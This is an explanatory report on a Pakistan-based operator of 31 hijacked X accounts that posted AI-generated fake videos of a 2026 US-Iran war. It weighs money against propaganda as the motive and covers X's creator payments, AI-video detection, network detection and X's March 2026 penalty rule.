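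Even if 99 out of 100 people who post fake war videos want money, the share could be well below 99% among those who run networks like this one. Running 31 hijacked accounts takes more trouble than posting a fake from one's own account, and people working for a government may be more common among those who go to that trouble.

X's records would show whether any of the 31 accounts had joined the payment programme and where their earnings went. If several accounts' earnings went to the same place, that would be strong evidence of a money-making scheme, but Bier didn't say whether X had found this. The records wouldn't show a payment made outside X, so the company couldn't easily rule out that somebody had hired the man.

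Bier also had a policy to argue for. Later in March he proposed paying users more for views from their own region, partly to discourage people abroad from chasing American audiences, and Musk paused the plan within hours, according to Marketing Edge, a Nigerian trade publication. A poor man in Pakistan posting fake war videos for American viewers was a good example of the problem Bier wanted to fix. His support for the policy could have made him quick to see money as the motive, though cases like this may equally have convinced him that the policy was needed.

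### The "IDF Girl" accounts

Bier's other argument was that X had recently done a "sweep" of pro-Israeli "IDF Girl" accounts run from Pakistan. He wrote that the people behind them cared only about "what gets impressions, not the political leaning".

Few people in Pakistan would promote the Israeli army out of conviction, so the accounts that did so suggest that someone was after an audience. But nobody has published their posts, and the man with the 31 accounts may not have run them. If he did, he was posing as an Israeli soldier while also faking news of the war, which would make a political motive hard to believe. If he didn't, they show only that Pakistan had a market for such accounts.

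Neither ThePrint's report nor Tress's shows what the 31 accounts posted. ThePrint did not clearly distinguish the two groups, and Tress took Bier to mean that the content was not only anti-Israel.

AI-generated female soldiers were popular elsewhere too. PolitiFact (2026) examined AI videos of women in American uniform. In one, a soldier asks viewers to support her by tapping "the little red plus" on her profile. Whoever made the video wanted followers but took little care over the details. The soldier says it is almost Christmas, although the video is dated 12 April, and the name on her uniform is gibberish.

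In October 2023, DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, described an earlier network of South Asian accounts that also aimed some of its posts at each side of a war, using copied text about the Israel-Palestine conflict.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) gives a more detailed example from Facebook. Its reporters interviewed a man in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a page with 192,000 followers that was full of AI-generated and miscaptioned posts attacking Muslims in Britain. He was a devout Muslim himself, and his other accounts shared verses from the Quran. He said he earned about $1,500 a month from Britain Today alone. "We have no interest in news," he told them in Urdu, and said he hadn't looked at what was said in the videos.

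He had learned the business by paying other creators and watching YouTube tutorials, one of which he sent to the reporters. In it, a man asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending topics, finds a summary of the latest news from the US-Iran war, and pastes it into CapCut, a video editor that turns the text into a video. Someone following those steps would end up posting about Iran even if they had no opinion about it. This closely fits Bier's description, although it concerns a different man and platform.

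### What X required before it paid

Anyone who wanted payments from X had to meet several conditions. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, the programme's help page, lists them, and ThePrint reported nearly the same ones in March 2026:

- an active X Premium subscription
- at least 500 verified followers, meaning followers who also pay for Premium
- at least 5 million organic impressions, those not bought as advertising, in the previous three months
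- a home in a supported country
- an identity check by Stripe, the company that processes the payments

X paid every two weeks, and the minimum payment was $30.

The 5 million impressions only got an account into the programme. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that under rules introduced in January, X paid only for views by paying subscribers in their Home timeline. X stopped paying for replies because, Bier said, people had been organising reply spam in Telegram groups to raise their payments. X paid more for views from subscribers on more expensive plans, and said it had more than doubled the total pool of money.

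These rules rewarded posts that spread widely among people who could afford a subscription. An English-language account about a war involving the United States would do well under them, wherever its owner lived. The new rules also made it harder for people to earn money by having their own accounts reply to each other, because a post had to reach real subscribers' timelines.

### Pakistan was not a supported country

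X's list of countries where Stripe could make payments includes India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka but not Pakistan, although X called the programme global. Pakistan is also missing from *Ads Revenue Sharing*, X's 2024 version of the same page. Jarral (2026) confirms in *The system that pays everyone but us*, a July column for a Pakistani newspaper, that X paid only through Stripe, which did not operate in Pakistan. The programme was therefore closed to "every Pakistan-based account", Jarral writes.

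Officially, nobody in Pakistan could collect the money, which is a problem for Bier's explanation. The operator would have needed a payout account in another country, perhaps through a relative in Dubai or London.

Pakistanis already had practice at this because of Facebook. In March 2025 its owner, Meta, stopped accepting Pakistani bank and tax details and told creators to supply details from an eligible country. Jarral reviewed the papers of a Pakistani news channel that responded by routing its earnings through the United Arab Emirates. Meta's fraud systems then flagged the arrangement as unusual, and the channel was still waiting for $59,065.94. The Express Tribune's *Why Facebook pages got demonetised and how to reclaim monetisation* warned page owners not to use "fake or borrowed details", which suggests that some were doing so.

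People without a helpful relative could try to buy a Stripe account. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account-selling sites by the security company DomainTools, found merchants claiming to offer Stripe accounts that had already passed the identity check. Some of these offers may be scams.

The man behind Britain Today was earning money more than a year after Meta stopped accepting Pakistani bank details, so he had evidently found a way round the rule. Bier, who knew X's payment programme from the inside, also assumed that people in Pakistan were profiting from it. Pakistan's absence from the list of eligible countries was an obstacle, but it probably would not have deterred someone already willing to use stolen accounts.

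### What 31 accounts could have earned

X does not publish its payment rates and did not answer BBC Verify's questions about them. Timothy Graham, the digital media researcher, estimated that X could pay about $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users.

An account that just reached the threshold of 5 million impressions in three months would earn $40 to $60 if every view came from a paying subscriber in the Home timeline. At that rate, the network of 31 accounts would earn $1,240 to $1,860. But many viewers don't pay for X. The true share of views that count is not public. If it were one in five, for example, the network would earn $248 to $372.

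The operator would also have had to pay for Premium subscriptions. These cost $8 a month, according to *How to Make Money on X (Twitter) in 2026*, a guide from the marketing software company Outfy, although the price varies by country. Subscriptions for 31 accounts over three months would cost $744, more than the network would earn if one in five views counted toward payment. To cover that at Graham's rates, between 40% and 60% of all views would have to come from paying subscribers.

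But Graham's estimate may be too low. Protos' *X keeps 99% of ad revenue from most creator payouts* cites a creator who reported earning seven cents per thousand impressions, or $70 per million. The article was written when the payments still depended on advertising. Another creator's rate, which Protos gives as a percentage of X's standard advertising price, works out at about $25 per million. The table applies both rates to the same 31 accounts.

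| Rate | One account, 5 million views | 31 accounts | 31 accounts, less $744 for Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, one view in five counts | $8–12 | $248–372 | loss of $372–496 |
| Graham, every view counts | $40–60 | $1,240–1,860 | $496–1,116 |
| Protos, lower example ($25 per million) | $125 | $3,875 | $3,131 |
| Protos, higher example ($70 per million) | $350 | $10,850 | $10,106 |

An American account also seems to have earned more than Graham's figures allow. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters*, interviewed Robby Lefkowitz, who posts provocative stories about dating in New York as "Murray Hill Guy". One of his posts in summer 2025 got more than 50 million views, and his next two-week payment was "in the thousands". At Graham's top rate, 50 million views would have earned $600 even if every viewer had been a subscriber. The comparison is rough, because the payment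 also covered his other posts and X later changed the formula, but it suggests that X sometimes paid several times Graham's estimate.

Lefkowitz told Roytburg that X typically paid him between $3,000 and $10,000 a month for two or three hours' work a day on a single account. At Graham's rates, the 31 accounts together would earn at most $620 a month, before the cost of Premium. But Lefkowitz is unusually successful, and accounts that barely qualify for payments are a poor guide to what a viral one can earn.

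Small sums in dollars can still be worth having in Pakistan. According to Jarral's column, a well-known Pakistani podcast made $359.40 from 11 million views in 28 days. That was roughly 100,000 rupees, which Jarral says is less than a social media manager costs. If every view had earned money at Graham's rates, the operator would have made between $165 and $372 a month after paying for Premium. The low end is a poor wage, and the high end is about what the podcast made. The man behind Britain Today was earning four times as much from one Facebook page.

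Graham called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for people in the programme. At his rates, someone would need at least 83 million views from paying subscribers to make $1,000. A few war fakes may have come near that, since BBC Verify found one with tens of millions of views. But most posts get far fewer, and the money would have gone mainly to whoever had the biggest hits.

### Three days after the renaming

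The accounts had little time to earn money as "Iran War Monitor". X probably found them about three days after their usernames changed, and it paid only every two weeks.

An account starting from zero would have needed about 1.7 million impressions a day to reach 5 million in three days. A single viral video could have drawn that many, but all 31 accounts would have needed 155 million in total, seven times the 21.9 million views that NewsGuard had counted on X by 4 March for the fakes it was following. Each account would also have needed 500 paying followers. Probably only a few, if any, could have qualified through the war videos alone.

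The identity checks were another problem, because the hijacker would have needed an owner's documents to enrol the account in that owner's name. He could have used his own name or a bought identity, but using the same one for all 31 accounts would have made it easy for X to connect them. If an owner had already enrolled, the earnings would have gone to that owner until the hijacker changed the payout details.

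All this makes it unlikely that he earned much from the war, but it is weaker evidence that he wasn't after money. He presumably didn't expect X to find him so soon, and he might have hoped to run the accounts for months. He also may not have known what X paid, because the formula was secret, and if he learned the trade from tutorials, he may have overestimated it.

### Other ways to make money from the accounts

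Some of these problems disappear if the accounts were already in the payment programme when he got hold of them. X counts impressions over three months, so an account that had been busy under another name could still have been eligible. Indicator has reported that people buy and sell accounts that are already earning. Kanchwala wrote that the 31 accounts had been "monetised" before X caught them, but gave no source.

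Many of the accounts that spread fake images and videos of the war met at least one of the conditions for payment. Silverman and Mantzarlis found a blue check mark on every account in their sample that had received a visible Community Note for a misleading AI image or video of the war. A check mark doesn't guarantee 5 million impressions or 500 paying followers, so their conclusion that all of these accounts were eligible for payment goes too far.

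He could also have used 30 of the accounts to promote the other one. When an account reposts a video, its followers see the original post, so the views go to the account that first posted it. He would then need only one identity check and one Premium subscription, at $24 for three months. If the network drew the same 155 million views, all for posts from that one account, and one view in five counted, he would make $224 to $348 instead of losing money. X said in January that it would penalise "inauthentic interactions", so this would have been risky. Giving all the accounts nearly the same name would also have made the reposting more obvious.

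Having 31 accounts may simply have improved the operator's chances of going viral. Very few posts do, and the same video can fail on one account and spread from another. If the accounts were stolen and new videos cost almost nothing to make, he could post from all 31 accounts and put his effort into whichever one gained an audience.

The operator may instead have meant to sell the accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 advertisements for social media accounts, collected from 11 online marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price for an X account was $17, and the median advertised following was about 3,000. At that price, 31 accounts would sell for $527. Pakistan was the third most common country that sellers listed as their own, after the United States and Ethiopia, though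 most of the advertisements named no country.

At $17 each, ordinary X accounts are hardly worth hacking one by one. An account with a large following could sell for much more, and an account can gain followers quickly during a war. The fake Sahar Emami account had more than 190,000 followers about two weeks after it began posting as the Iranian news anchor. A buyer could also rename an account called "Iran War Monitor", just as the operator had. An account would be more valuable if the seller could show that it earned money. In Beluri and colleagues' data, which covers several platforms, the median monthly income was $136 among accounts whose sellers claimed one.

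The man in Pakistan could have been after money even if he earned nothing from X, because an audience can bring in money in other ways. Lefkowitz received $1,500 from the betting site Polymarket for one post. Beluri and colleagues found that 610 of the X accounts for sale had posted scams, and cryptocurrency scams were by far the most common kind across the platforms they studied. There is no evidence that the man in Pakistan was planning anything like this, and Bier mentioned only X's own payments.

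### The case for propaganda

Several publications presented the accounts as propaganda for Iran. NDTV wrote that the man was pushing "pro-Iran content", but in the same article quoted Bier saying that such people don't care about politics. It did not describe any of the videos or cite anyone who had seen them.

The AI-written summary in the OECD entry probably took its "pro-Iran content" from press reports such as NDTV's, and it adds no evidence.

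Bulut, in an opinion article for the Jewish news agency JNS, went further. The headline calls the videos "Iranian war propaganda", and the article groups them with state-run campaigns by Iran and what it calls "media jihad". The article adds no evidence about the operator, and Bulut also accepts that people were posting fake war content to game X's payments. Apostolos Pistolas, an analyst quoted in the article, says that networks often traced to Pakistan post pro-Iran content "for ad revenue or clicks", which is close to what Bier said.

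Kanchwala saw "the hallmarks of a classic influence campaign" in the hijacked accounts, the coordinated renaming and the steady stream of content. Propagandists use these methods, as the Russian campaign on Bluesky showed, but someone trying to build an audience for money would use them too, so they don't show which motive the operator had.

The videos might not show the operator's motive either. Even if all 31 accounts posted only videos of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv, the operator could be a supporter of Iran or someone who had noticed how many views such videos were getting. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had far more material on the two pro-Iranian networks it studied and still could not establish their motive.

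Posts on less exciting subjects would reveal more about the operator's motive. Graphika (2026), a company that studies online influence operations, followed accounts that supported the Iranian government during the war. In early May, accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X promoted China's rejection of American sanctions on refineries that buy Iranian oil. Hardly anybody would choose that subject to get views. If the "Iran War Monitor" accounts had posted about the refinery sanctions, or had supported Iran for months before the war, the propaganda explanation would look much stronger. Their name is, if anything, evidence against that explanation, because a "monitor" can report on either side.

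404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* argues that an earlier set of supposedly American accounts, such as "Ivanka News" in Nigeria, existed because platforms pay for attention. Many users had suspected psychological operations when X's "About this account" feature revealed where the accounts were based.

The motive could also have been mixed. Someone sympathetic to Iran could have enjoyed posting fake Iranian victories while hoping to be paid for them. Or a client with political aims could have hired a man who only wanted the fee, which is roughly what the user who questioned Bier had in mind. There is no evidence of a client, and the man could easily have thought of faking war videos that week without one. Of the possible explanations, money best fits what other people in Pakistan were doing at the time.

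### The effect on viewers

A fake video of a missile strike can do harm whether or not the person who posted it supports Iran. It misleads people who believe it, and Mahsa Alimardani, who studies Iran at the Oxford Internet Institute, told BBC Verify that such videos also damage people's trust in verified information and "make it much harder to document real evidence".

The man behind Britain Today, for example, posted an AI video of Keir Starmer in Islamic dress that circulated widely a week after the war began. In it, the fake prime minister called Britain "a proud Muslim country" and praised criminals and rape gangs. The video had around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. Viewers could not have known that the man who posted it was a devout Muslim in Pakistan. He told the reporters that his English was too poor to understand what he was posting, though they doubted that he could have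 missed what the pictures showed. "I just knew that I was getting views," he said. He deleted many of the posts after the reporters contacted him, but the Starmer video stayed on Instagram until Meta removed the account.

The 31 accounts could likewise have worked as propaganda for Iran even if their operator had no interest in who won.

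## How was the network found, and what could outsiders see?

X has not explained how it found the network. Bier wrote that the company had found the man "last night" and was "getting much faster at detecting this", but he gave no earlier figure for comparison.

X probably found the man on the evening of 2 March, about three days after the usernames changed. The gap could be anywhere from two and a half to four and a half days, depending on Bier's time zone and the hour of the discovery. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Bier also said 2 March was X's biggest day ever for usage, so X was searching through more activity than usual.

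Kanchwala wrote that the network came to light partly because of the Sora 2 video of an attack on Tel Aviv, but the account that posted it probably had nothing to do with the network.

X had to establish both that the videos were AI-generated and that one person ran all 31 accounts. Proving one would not prove the other, because hundreds of unrelated people can share the same fake, and a platform can link accounts through their login records without anyone watching the videos.

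### Recognising an AI-generated video

When Bier announced the new payment rule, he said X would identify AI fakes through Community Notes or metadata, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis. He was explaining how X would enforce the rule, and X may have found the 31 accounts another way.

Provenance metadata is data attached to a file that records how it was made, including any use of AI tools. One widely used standard is Content Credentials, also called C2PA after the industry coalition behind it. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares it to a digital passport. An AI tool that follows the standard adds a record to each video it makes. A platform can read that record when someone uploads the video and label the post.

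In a test by Indicator, saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata. Platforms label AI content unreliably. In a March 2026 audit, Indicator made more than 200 AI images and videos and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The audit did not include X.

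A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID adds a pattern that people can't perceive but a detector can find. BBC Verify used the detector on the fabricated satellite picture of the American base in Bahrain and found that someone had made or edited it with a Google AI tool. According to EBU, the detector also confirmed that Google AI had produced a picture the Iranian embassy in Austria published of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Users can upload a video to Google's Gemini chatbot, which checks the picture and sound for the watermark and reports which parts contain it.

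SynthID can identify only material from tools that add its watermark. In a review of detection tools after summer 2026, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also adopted SynthID, but that its public detector accepted only still images and audio, so researchers were trying screenshots to check videos. Heavy compression or editing can also hide the watermark, and the EBU saw Google's detector miss it in a photo of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI.

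A positive result is therefore good evidence that someone used AI, but a negative one means little. Nvidia's newer detector works without a watermark by scoring each frame for statistical traces that AI tools often leave in video. EBU had mixed results with the demo.

People can still spot some fakes themselves. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (Factnameh, 2026) describes a video in which missiles fall on an Israeli city in a pattern like rain and make no sound when they hit. But Tal Hagin, an open-source intelligence analyst, told PolitiFact (2026) that fakes are becoming harder "for seasoned experts to identify".

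### Grok's wrong answers

Many users asked Grok instead. RTÉ found that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on 28 February, from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March Musk encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

Grok's answers were often wrong, as BBC Verify found with the fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Factnameh found that Grok's answer about the silent missile video depended on the language of the question. In English, Grok described the video as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza.

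Grok also misidentified real footage. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a video showed flames in the drainage canals along a boulevard, and Grok identified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Bier told the chatbot to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note", but got the same wrong answer. When users asked about real footage of the bombed girls' school in Minab, Grok attributed it to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, according to Factnameh, and to a 2021 attack in Kabul, according to RTÉ.

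Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question, rather than examining the image as a human investigator would. Asking whether a video shows Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv, for example, already suggests an answer.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had already examined Grok's errors in the first days of the previous war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X.

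There is no evidence that X's staff used Grok to find the man in Pakistan, so Grok's mistakes are a poor measure of how well X can detect such networks. But anyone who asked Grok about an "Iran War Monitor" video could easily have been told it was real.

### Recognising that one person runs many accounts

Even a perfect AI-video detector could not have shown that one man ran all 31 accounts. Platforms can look for such links in records that outsiders can't see. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* lists IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. DiResta used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that worked with data from Twitter.

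X has not said which of these signals it used. In general, platforms can use them like this:

- **Shared logins and devices.** One phone used for many accounts is strong evidence. A shared IP address is weaker, because mobile networks often put many customers behind one address.
- **Simultaneous renaming.** A platform knows when each username changed. If 31 old accounts take almost the same name on the same day, a simple search of those records could find them.
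- **Matching posts.** A platform can look for accounts that upload the same video with the same caption within minutes of each other. This works less well during a war, when strangers copy one another's posts all day.

These signals are most useful together. X could have started with one account, perhaps after a fake went viral or a locked-out owner complained, and then looked for others that used the same phone. Or it could have searched for new usernames containing "Iran War" and checked who was behind them. Bier mentioned the renaming in his post, so X had noticed it by then, but it may have found the accounts some other way first.

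Even so, according to DiResta, Twitter's technical records did not always establish who ran a network or what that person wanted.

### What "About this account" shows

Outsiders can see a little information about an X account by clicking the join date on its profile, which opens "About this account". According to NDTV (2025), this shows when the account was created, its location, how many times its username has changed and when it last changed, and how the user connects to X, such as through a particular app store.

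Anyone who opened the feature in early March for the hijacked account of Helen, the invented birdwatcher, would have seen a 2013 join date, a username change in February 2026 and, if X had it right, a location of Pakistan or South Asia. Those details would be a good reason to distrust the account, but the feature does not show old usernames, so it would not lead back to Helen. It also covers only one account at a time, so a viewer would have no sign that 30 others had the same operator.

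The location X shows for an account can be wrong. X infers it from where users "often connect", according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*. Axios (2025) reported X's warning that "recent travel or temporary relocation" can affect it. A VPN can also make it wrong, because X sees the address of the VPN's server. Someone in Lahore who always connects through a server in Dallas may appear to live in the United States.

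Mistakes appeared as soon as the feature came out. X showed one user living in Canada as being in the United States, which Bier blamed on the satellite internet service Starlink. Another user complained that X listed Korea as the place where they had created their account, and Bier replied that the user had registered through a VPN in 2022.

X now warns on some accounts that the location may be inaccurate. This does not prove that the user is hiding anything, because some internet providers route traffic through proxies without any action by the user (Fortune, 2025). Bier said an update would make the feature 99.99% accurate, but nobody outside X could verify this. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) criticised X for not explaining how it determines locations and warned that the feature could endanger activists and journalists who rely on anonymity.

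X lets users show a region instead of a country, an option intended for places "where speech has penalties". An account in Pakistan could then appear under "South Asia", along with accounts in India.

By 11 March, the eight accounts that FDD found posing as Chinese, Russian and North Korean outlets had reposted one another 286 times and published identical content 132 times. This reposting and duplication is much better evidence of a coordinated network than the location labels alone.

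### How outsiders found two other networks

The best public example of outside detection is the April 2026 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Its analysts had no access to login or device records, so they worked from what anyone could see on X:

1. They found the first accounts in X's "For You" timeline, where an algorithm chooses the posts.
2. They recorded each account's public details by hand, including its usernames, creation date, check mark, location and app store.
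3. They used social listening tools, which search and count public posts, to see which accounts reposted one another. This led them to more accounts.
4. They mapped these connections to find the most influential and closely coordinated accounts.
5. They measured views, likes and reposts, and looked for identical posts that several accounts had published within a short time.

ISD found two networks this way and named them BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. The figures cover the first month of the war.

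| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 23 | 18 |
| Views | 772 million | 370 million |
| Reposts of other accounts in the network, as a share of all reposts | 82% | 91% |
| Username changes | 80% of accounts since the war began | all accounts in March |
| Location shown by X | all in West Asia | 14 in South or Southeast Asia |
| X Premium | nearly two-thirds bought it from February onwards | all had it |

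The strongest evidence that the accounts were connected is that 18 of them took 91% of their reposts from one another. ISD gives no comparison figure for ordinary accounts, but unrelated accounts would be unlikely to do this when they could repost from anyone on X. Seven Verified4War accounts also shared the same image about the supposed death of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, with similar or identical text within 24 hours.

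Verified4War mainly promoted one account, "Times of Iran News", which was created in 2021 and had changed its name 69 times. The network reposted the account nearly 300 times, and the account received about 40% of the network's views, or roughly 150 million. X may have found the 31 accounts within days, but it left this one up for weeks and removed it shortly after ISD's month of monitoring ended. ISD could not tell whether X knew that the accounts it removed from the two networks were connected.

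ISD's method can show that accounts work together, but not that one person runs them. A group of people who agreed to repost one another would leave much the same pattern. Deciding which accounts belong to the network also takes judgement. Four of the Verified4War accounts did not match the usual locations, but ISD included them because they were similar to the rest in other ways and often in contact with them.

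The method is also more likely to find successful networks, because the analysts started with posts that X's algorithm was already recommending. They could have missed a network with a small audience or one whose accounts never reposted one another, and either could be true of the 31 accounts.

Nothing links BRICS4CLICKS or Verified4War to the man in Pakistan. Most of Verified4War's accounts were in South or Southeast Asia, which makes it the closer match of the two, but that region has a huge population, and ISD did not report that the accounts were hijacked. Both networks were still active weeks after X found the man. Their motive is unclear, and ISD found no firm evidence of state backing, although Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS.

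Pakistan's state news agency, APP, blamed Indians for some of the same accounts. Its *Disinfo campaign busted* (2026) lists two accounts that ISD also named, "Times of Iran News" and "INN Iran National News", as part of an alleged campaign by Indians and Afghans against Pakistan. APP's evidence includes earlier locations for "Times of Iran News" in the Indian state of Bihar and old usernames linked to Indian identities. The agency belongs to one side of a bitter rivalry, so its conclusion needs independent support. Old usernames are also poor evidence of who runs an account now, because they may belong to a previous owner if the account was hijacked or bought.

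### The Chinese bot farm X announced in August

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Among other things, their posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the size of their audience or what the other accounts were doing.

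X did not name the accounts, but it published screenshots of some posts. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, noticed an obscure hashtag in them, "capacityauction", and searched for it in a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended X accounts. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and said, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

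The posts Linvill found were seven months old and had reached almost nobody, although the announcement about 200,000 accounts had made the campaign sound major. X had probably suspended the accounts before they gained any followers.

OpenAI also provided independent evidence. In June it had described a set of accounts posting ChatGPT-generated text and images on X with the same hashtag. DiResta thinks this was at least partly the same network, and says OpenAI linked its operators to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Outsiders could therefore check some of the posts, their dates and their audience, and compare X's statement with OpenAI's findings, but they could not check the figure of 200,000.

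Bier's March post had no screenshots or hashtags, so outsiders could check none of this for the 31 accounts.

Twitter once shared much more with outsiders about such networks. In October 2020 it announced that it had removed a network that hijacked real accounts to post about Black Lives Matter, and it attributed the network to Iran. Researchers could study the accounts' behaviour, tweets and images, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Hacked and Hoaxed* (2020) judged the messages unrefined and their spread ineffective.

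Two years later, Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which had no likes. Musk bought the company the day after that release, and its cooperation with researchers broke down within months, according to DiResta.

Linvill's approach might still work for the 31 accounts. A researcher with stored data from X could search for accounts called "Iran War Monitor" in the days after 27 February and check whether their numeric IDs had previously been attached to other usernames. Some of these accounts might be genuine, since the name is an obvious choice. But a group of old accounts that all adopted the name on the same day would be a strong lead, and their posts would show what the man in Pakistan had been sharing.

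## Did X's new rules take away the incentive?

X's new rules probably made fake war videos less attractive to people who earned money through their own accounts, but they did much less to discourage people using stolen accounts. X has not published how many people lost payments over such videos, so nobody outside the company can measure the effect.

### The rule of 3 March

Bier announced the first rule on 3 March 2026. Anyone in Creator Revenue Sharing who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their payments for 90 days. A second violation would end the payments permanently. Bier argued that people needed authentic information during a war, and that AI had made misleading content "trivial" to create.

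Bier wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that X would find violations through "any post with a Community Note" and through metadata "or other signals" from AI tools. He did not explain the other signals. Metadata often disappears before a video reaches X, so the rule depended heavily on Community Notes.

Before the new rules, X had never required users to disclose AI content, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It already watermarked Grok's images and videos, and it was testing a switch that would let users mark any post as containing AI material. The switch had no release date, so creators presumably had to write the disclosure themselves at first.

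In October 2023 Musk announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn money. The March rule was harsher, because a single unlabelled video could cost a creator three months' income from all their posts. For an account that barely qualified for payments, that might be $40 to $60 at Timothy Graham's rates. For Robby Lefkowitz, the "Murray Hill Guy", three typical months would be worth $9,000 to $30,000.

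### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies only to AI-generated videos of armed conflict posted by people in the payment programme. It does not cover:

- AI-generated images, such as the fabricated satellite picture of the American base in Bahrain
- old footage from other wars, or recordings of video games
- AI videos of other subjects, such as earthquakes or riots
- accounts that X doesn't pay
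- AI war videos that carry a disclosure, however misleading they are otherwise

X also leaves the video online. 404 Media described an AI video of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem, which users had shared thousands of times. The post had a Community Note and the account had a blue check mark, so the rule was meant for cases like this. 404 Media objected that X was leaving its users to police the site and that offenders faced suspension only from the payments, not from X itself.

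### How many fakes did Community Notes catch?

Silverman and Mantzarlis also used their count of AI fakes, which covered notes published by the night of Monday 2 March, to judge how well Community Notes would work as a trigger. The 11 posts with visible notes had over 36 million views and included videos of destruction in Dubai and fake images of Khamenei's corpse. The posts with the 38 hidden notes had 47 million views, about 57% of the combined total.

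Silverman and Mantzarlis assumed that X would not punish creators over notes it didn't display. Bier's phrase "any post with a Community Note" leaves some doubt, but theirs is the sensible reading. If a proposed note were enough to trigger a penalty, people could cut off a rival's income by writing one.

The gap exists because a note must win support from people who usually disagree. X's software checks this by comparing contributors' ratings of the note with their ratings of earlier notes.

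Suppose someone posts an AI video of Iranian missiles flattening Tel Aviv, and 40 contributors quickly rate a corrective note as helpful. If those 40 have nearly always agreed with one another in the past, X keeps the note hidden until people who tend to rate notes differently also find it helpful. Those people may dislike the note or never see it.

The 38 hidden notes in the sample did not have enough ratings, so some may have appeared later, but by then many people had already watched the videos. Social Media Today, a trade publication, cites a 2025 Bloomberg analysis that found fewer than 10% of proposed notes ever appear. In Indicator's sample, 11 of the 49 notes (22%) had appeared. Of the 49, 21 cited a fact-checking website, so X's penalties also depended on how quickly professional fact-checkers worked.

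The data ended the night before Bier announced the rule, so the check shows what the rule might have caught, not whether it changed anyone's behaviour. It may overstate the rule's reach, because the sample included images, which the rule doesn't cover. It also leaves out fakes that nobody had proposed a note for.

The same figures are partly good news for X, though. The 11 posts with visible notes averaged about 3.3 million views each, while the other posts had about 1.2 million views for each hidden note. Popular posts probably get more raters, which would help their notes appear. Since X pays according to views, the rule could miss most of the fakes and still reach many of the people earning the most from them.

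### The case for the rule

Silverman and Mantzarlis called the policy "a step in the right direction", despite its gaps. Tress also expected it to discourage users. If Bier was right that nearly everyone posting these videos wanted money, it made sense to start with the payments.

The rule is also fairly mild. A creator can avoid the penalty by adding a few words to the post, and X doesn't have to remove anything. If X penalizes a creator by mistake, the creator loses some income but can keep posting.

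This may be why it appealed to people who usually oppose such measures. Sarah Rogers, a senior US State Department official, called it "a great complement" to Community Notes. Silverman and Mantzarlis were surprised, because Rogers had helped restrict travel to the United States for five people who research disinformation or help regulate platforms.

### Less than two weeks later

In mid-March, AFP's fact-checkers were still finding AI videos of the war on X, many of them from accounts with blue check marks, according to *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), an AFP report carried by The News. The videos showed a destroyed US Navy fleet, a tearful American soldier in a bombed embassy, and captured troops kneeling beside Iranian flags.

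Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. He did not think creators had "been dissuaded" from posting misleading material. He cited an AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, posted by an account with a blue check mark. The clip had more views than Bier's announcement of the crackdown.

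The AI video of the Burj Khalifa that Bier had asked a user to label was still online, with more than two million views. AFP asked X how many accounts had lost their payments since the announcement, but X did not respond.

Bodnar's observation is good evidence that the rule did not stop the fakes, but it doesn't show that the rule had no effect. He monitors feeds where he expects to find misleading content, and he gave no count from before the rule. Some people may have stopped posting fakes while others took their place, as the war was still drawing huge audiences. Some who kept posting may have cared more about the war than about the payments. His institute also found unlabelled AI clips in the two pro-Iranian networks it followed through March.

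### Would it deter someone using stolen accounts?

Lefkowitz has spent more than two years building one account, and a 90-day suspension would hurt him badly. The man in Pakistan had 31 accounts that belonged to other people, so if one lost its payments, he could move on to the next. The typical asking price for another X account was $17.

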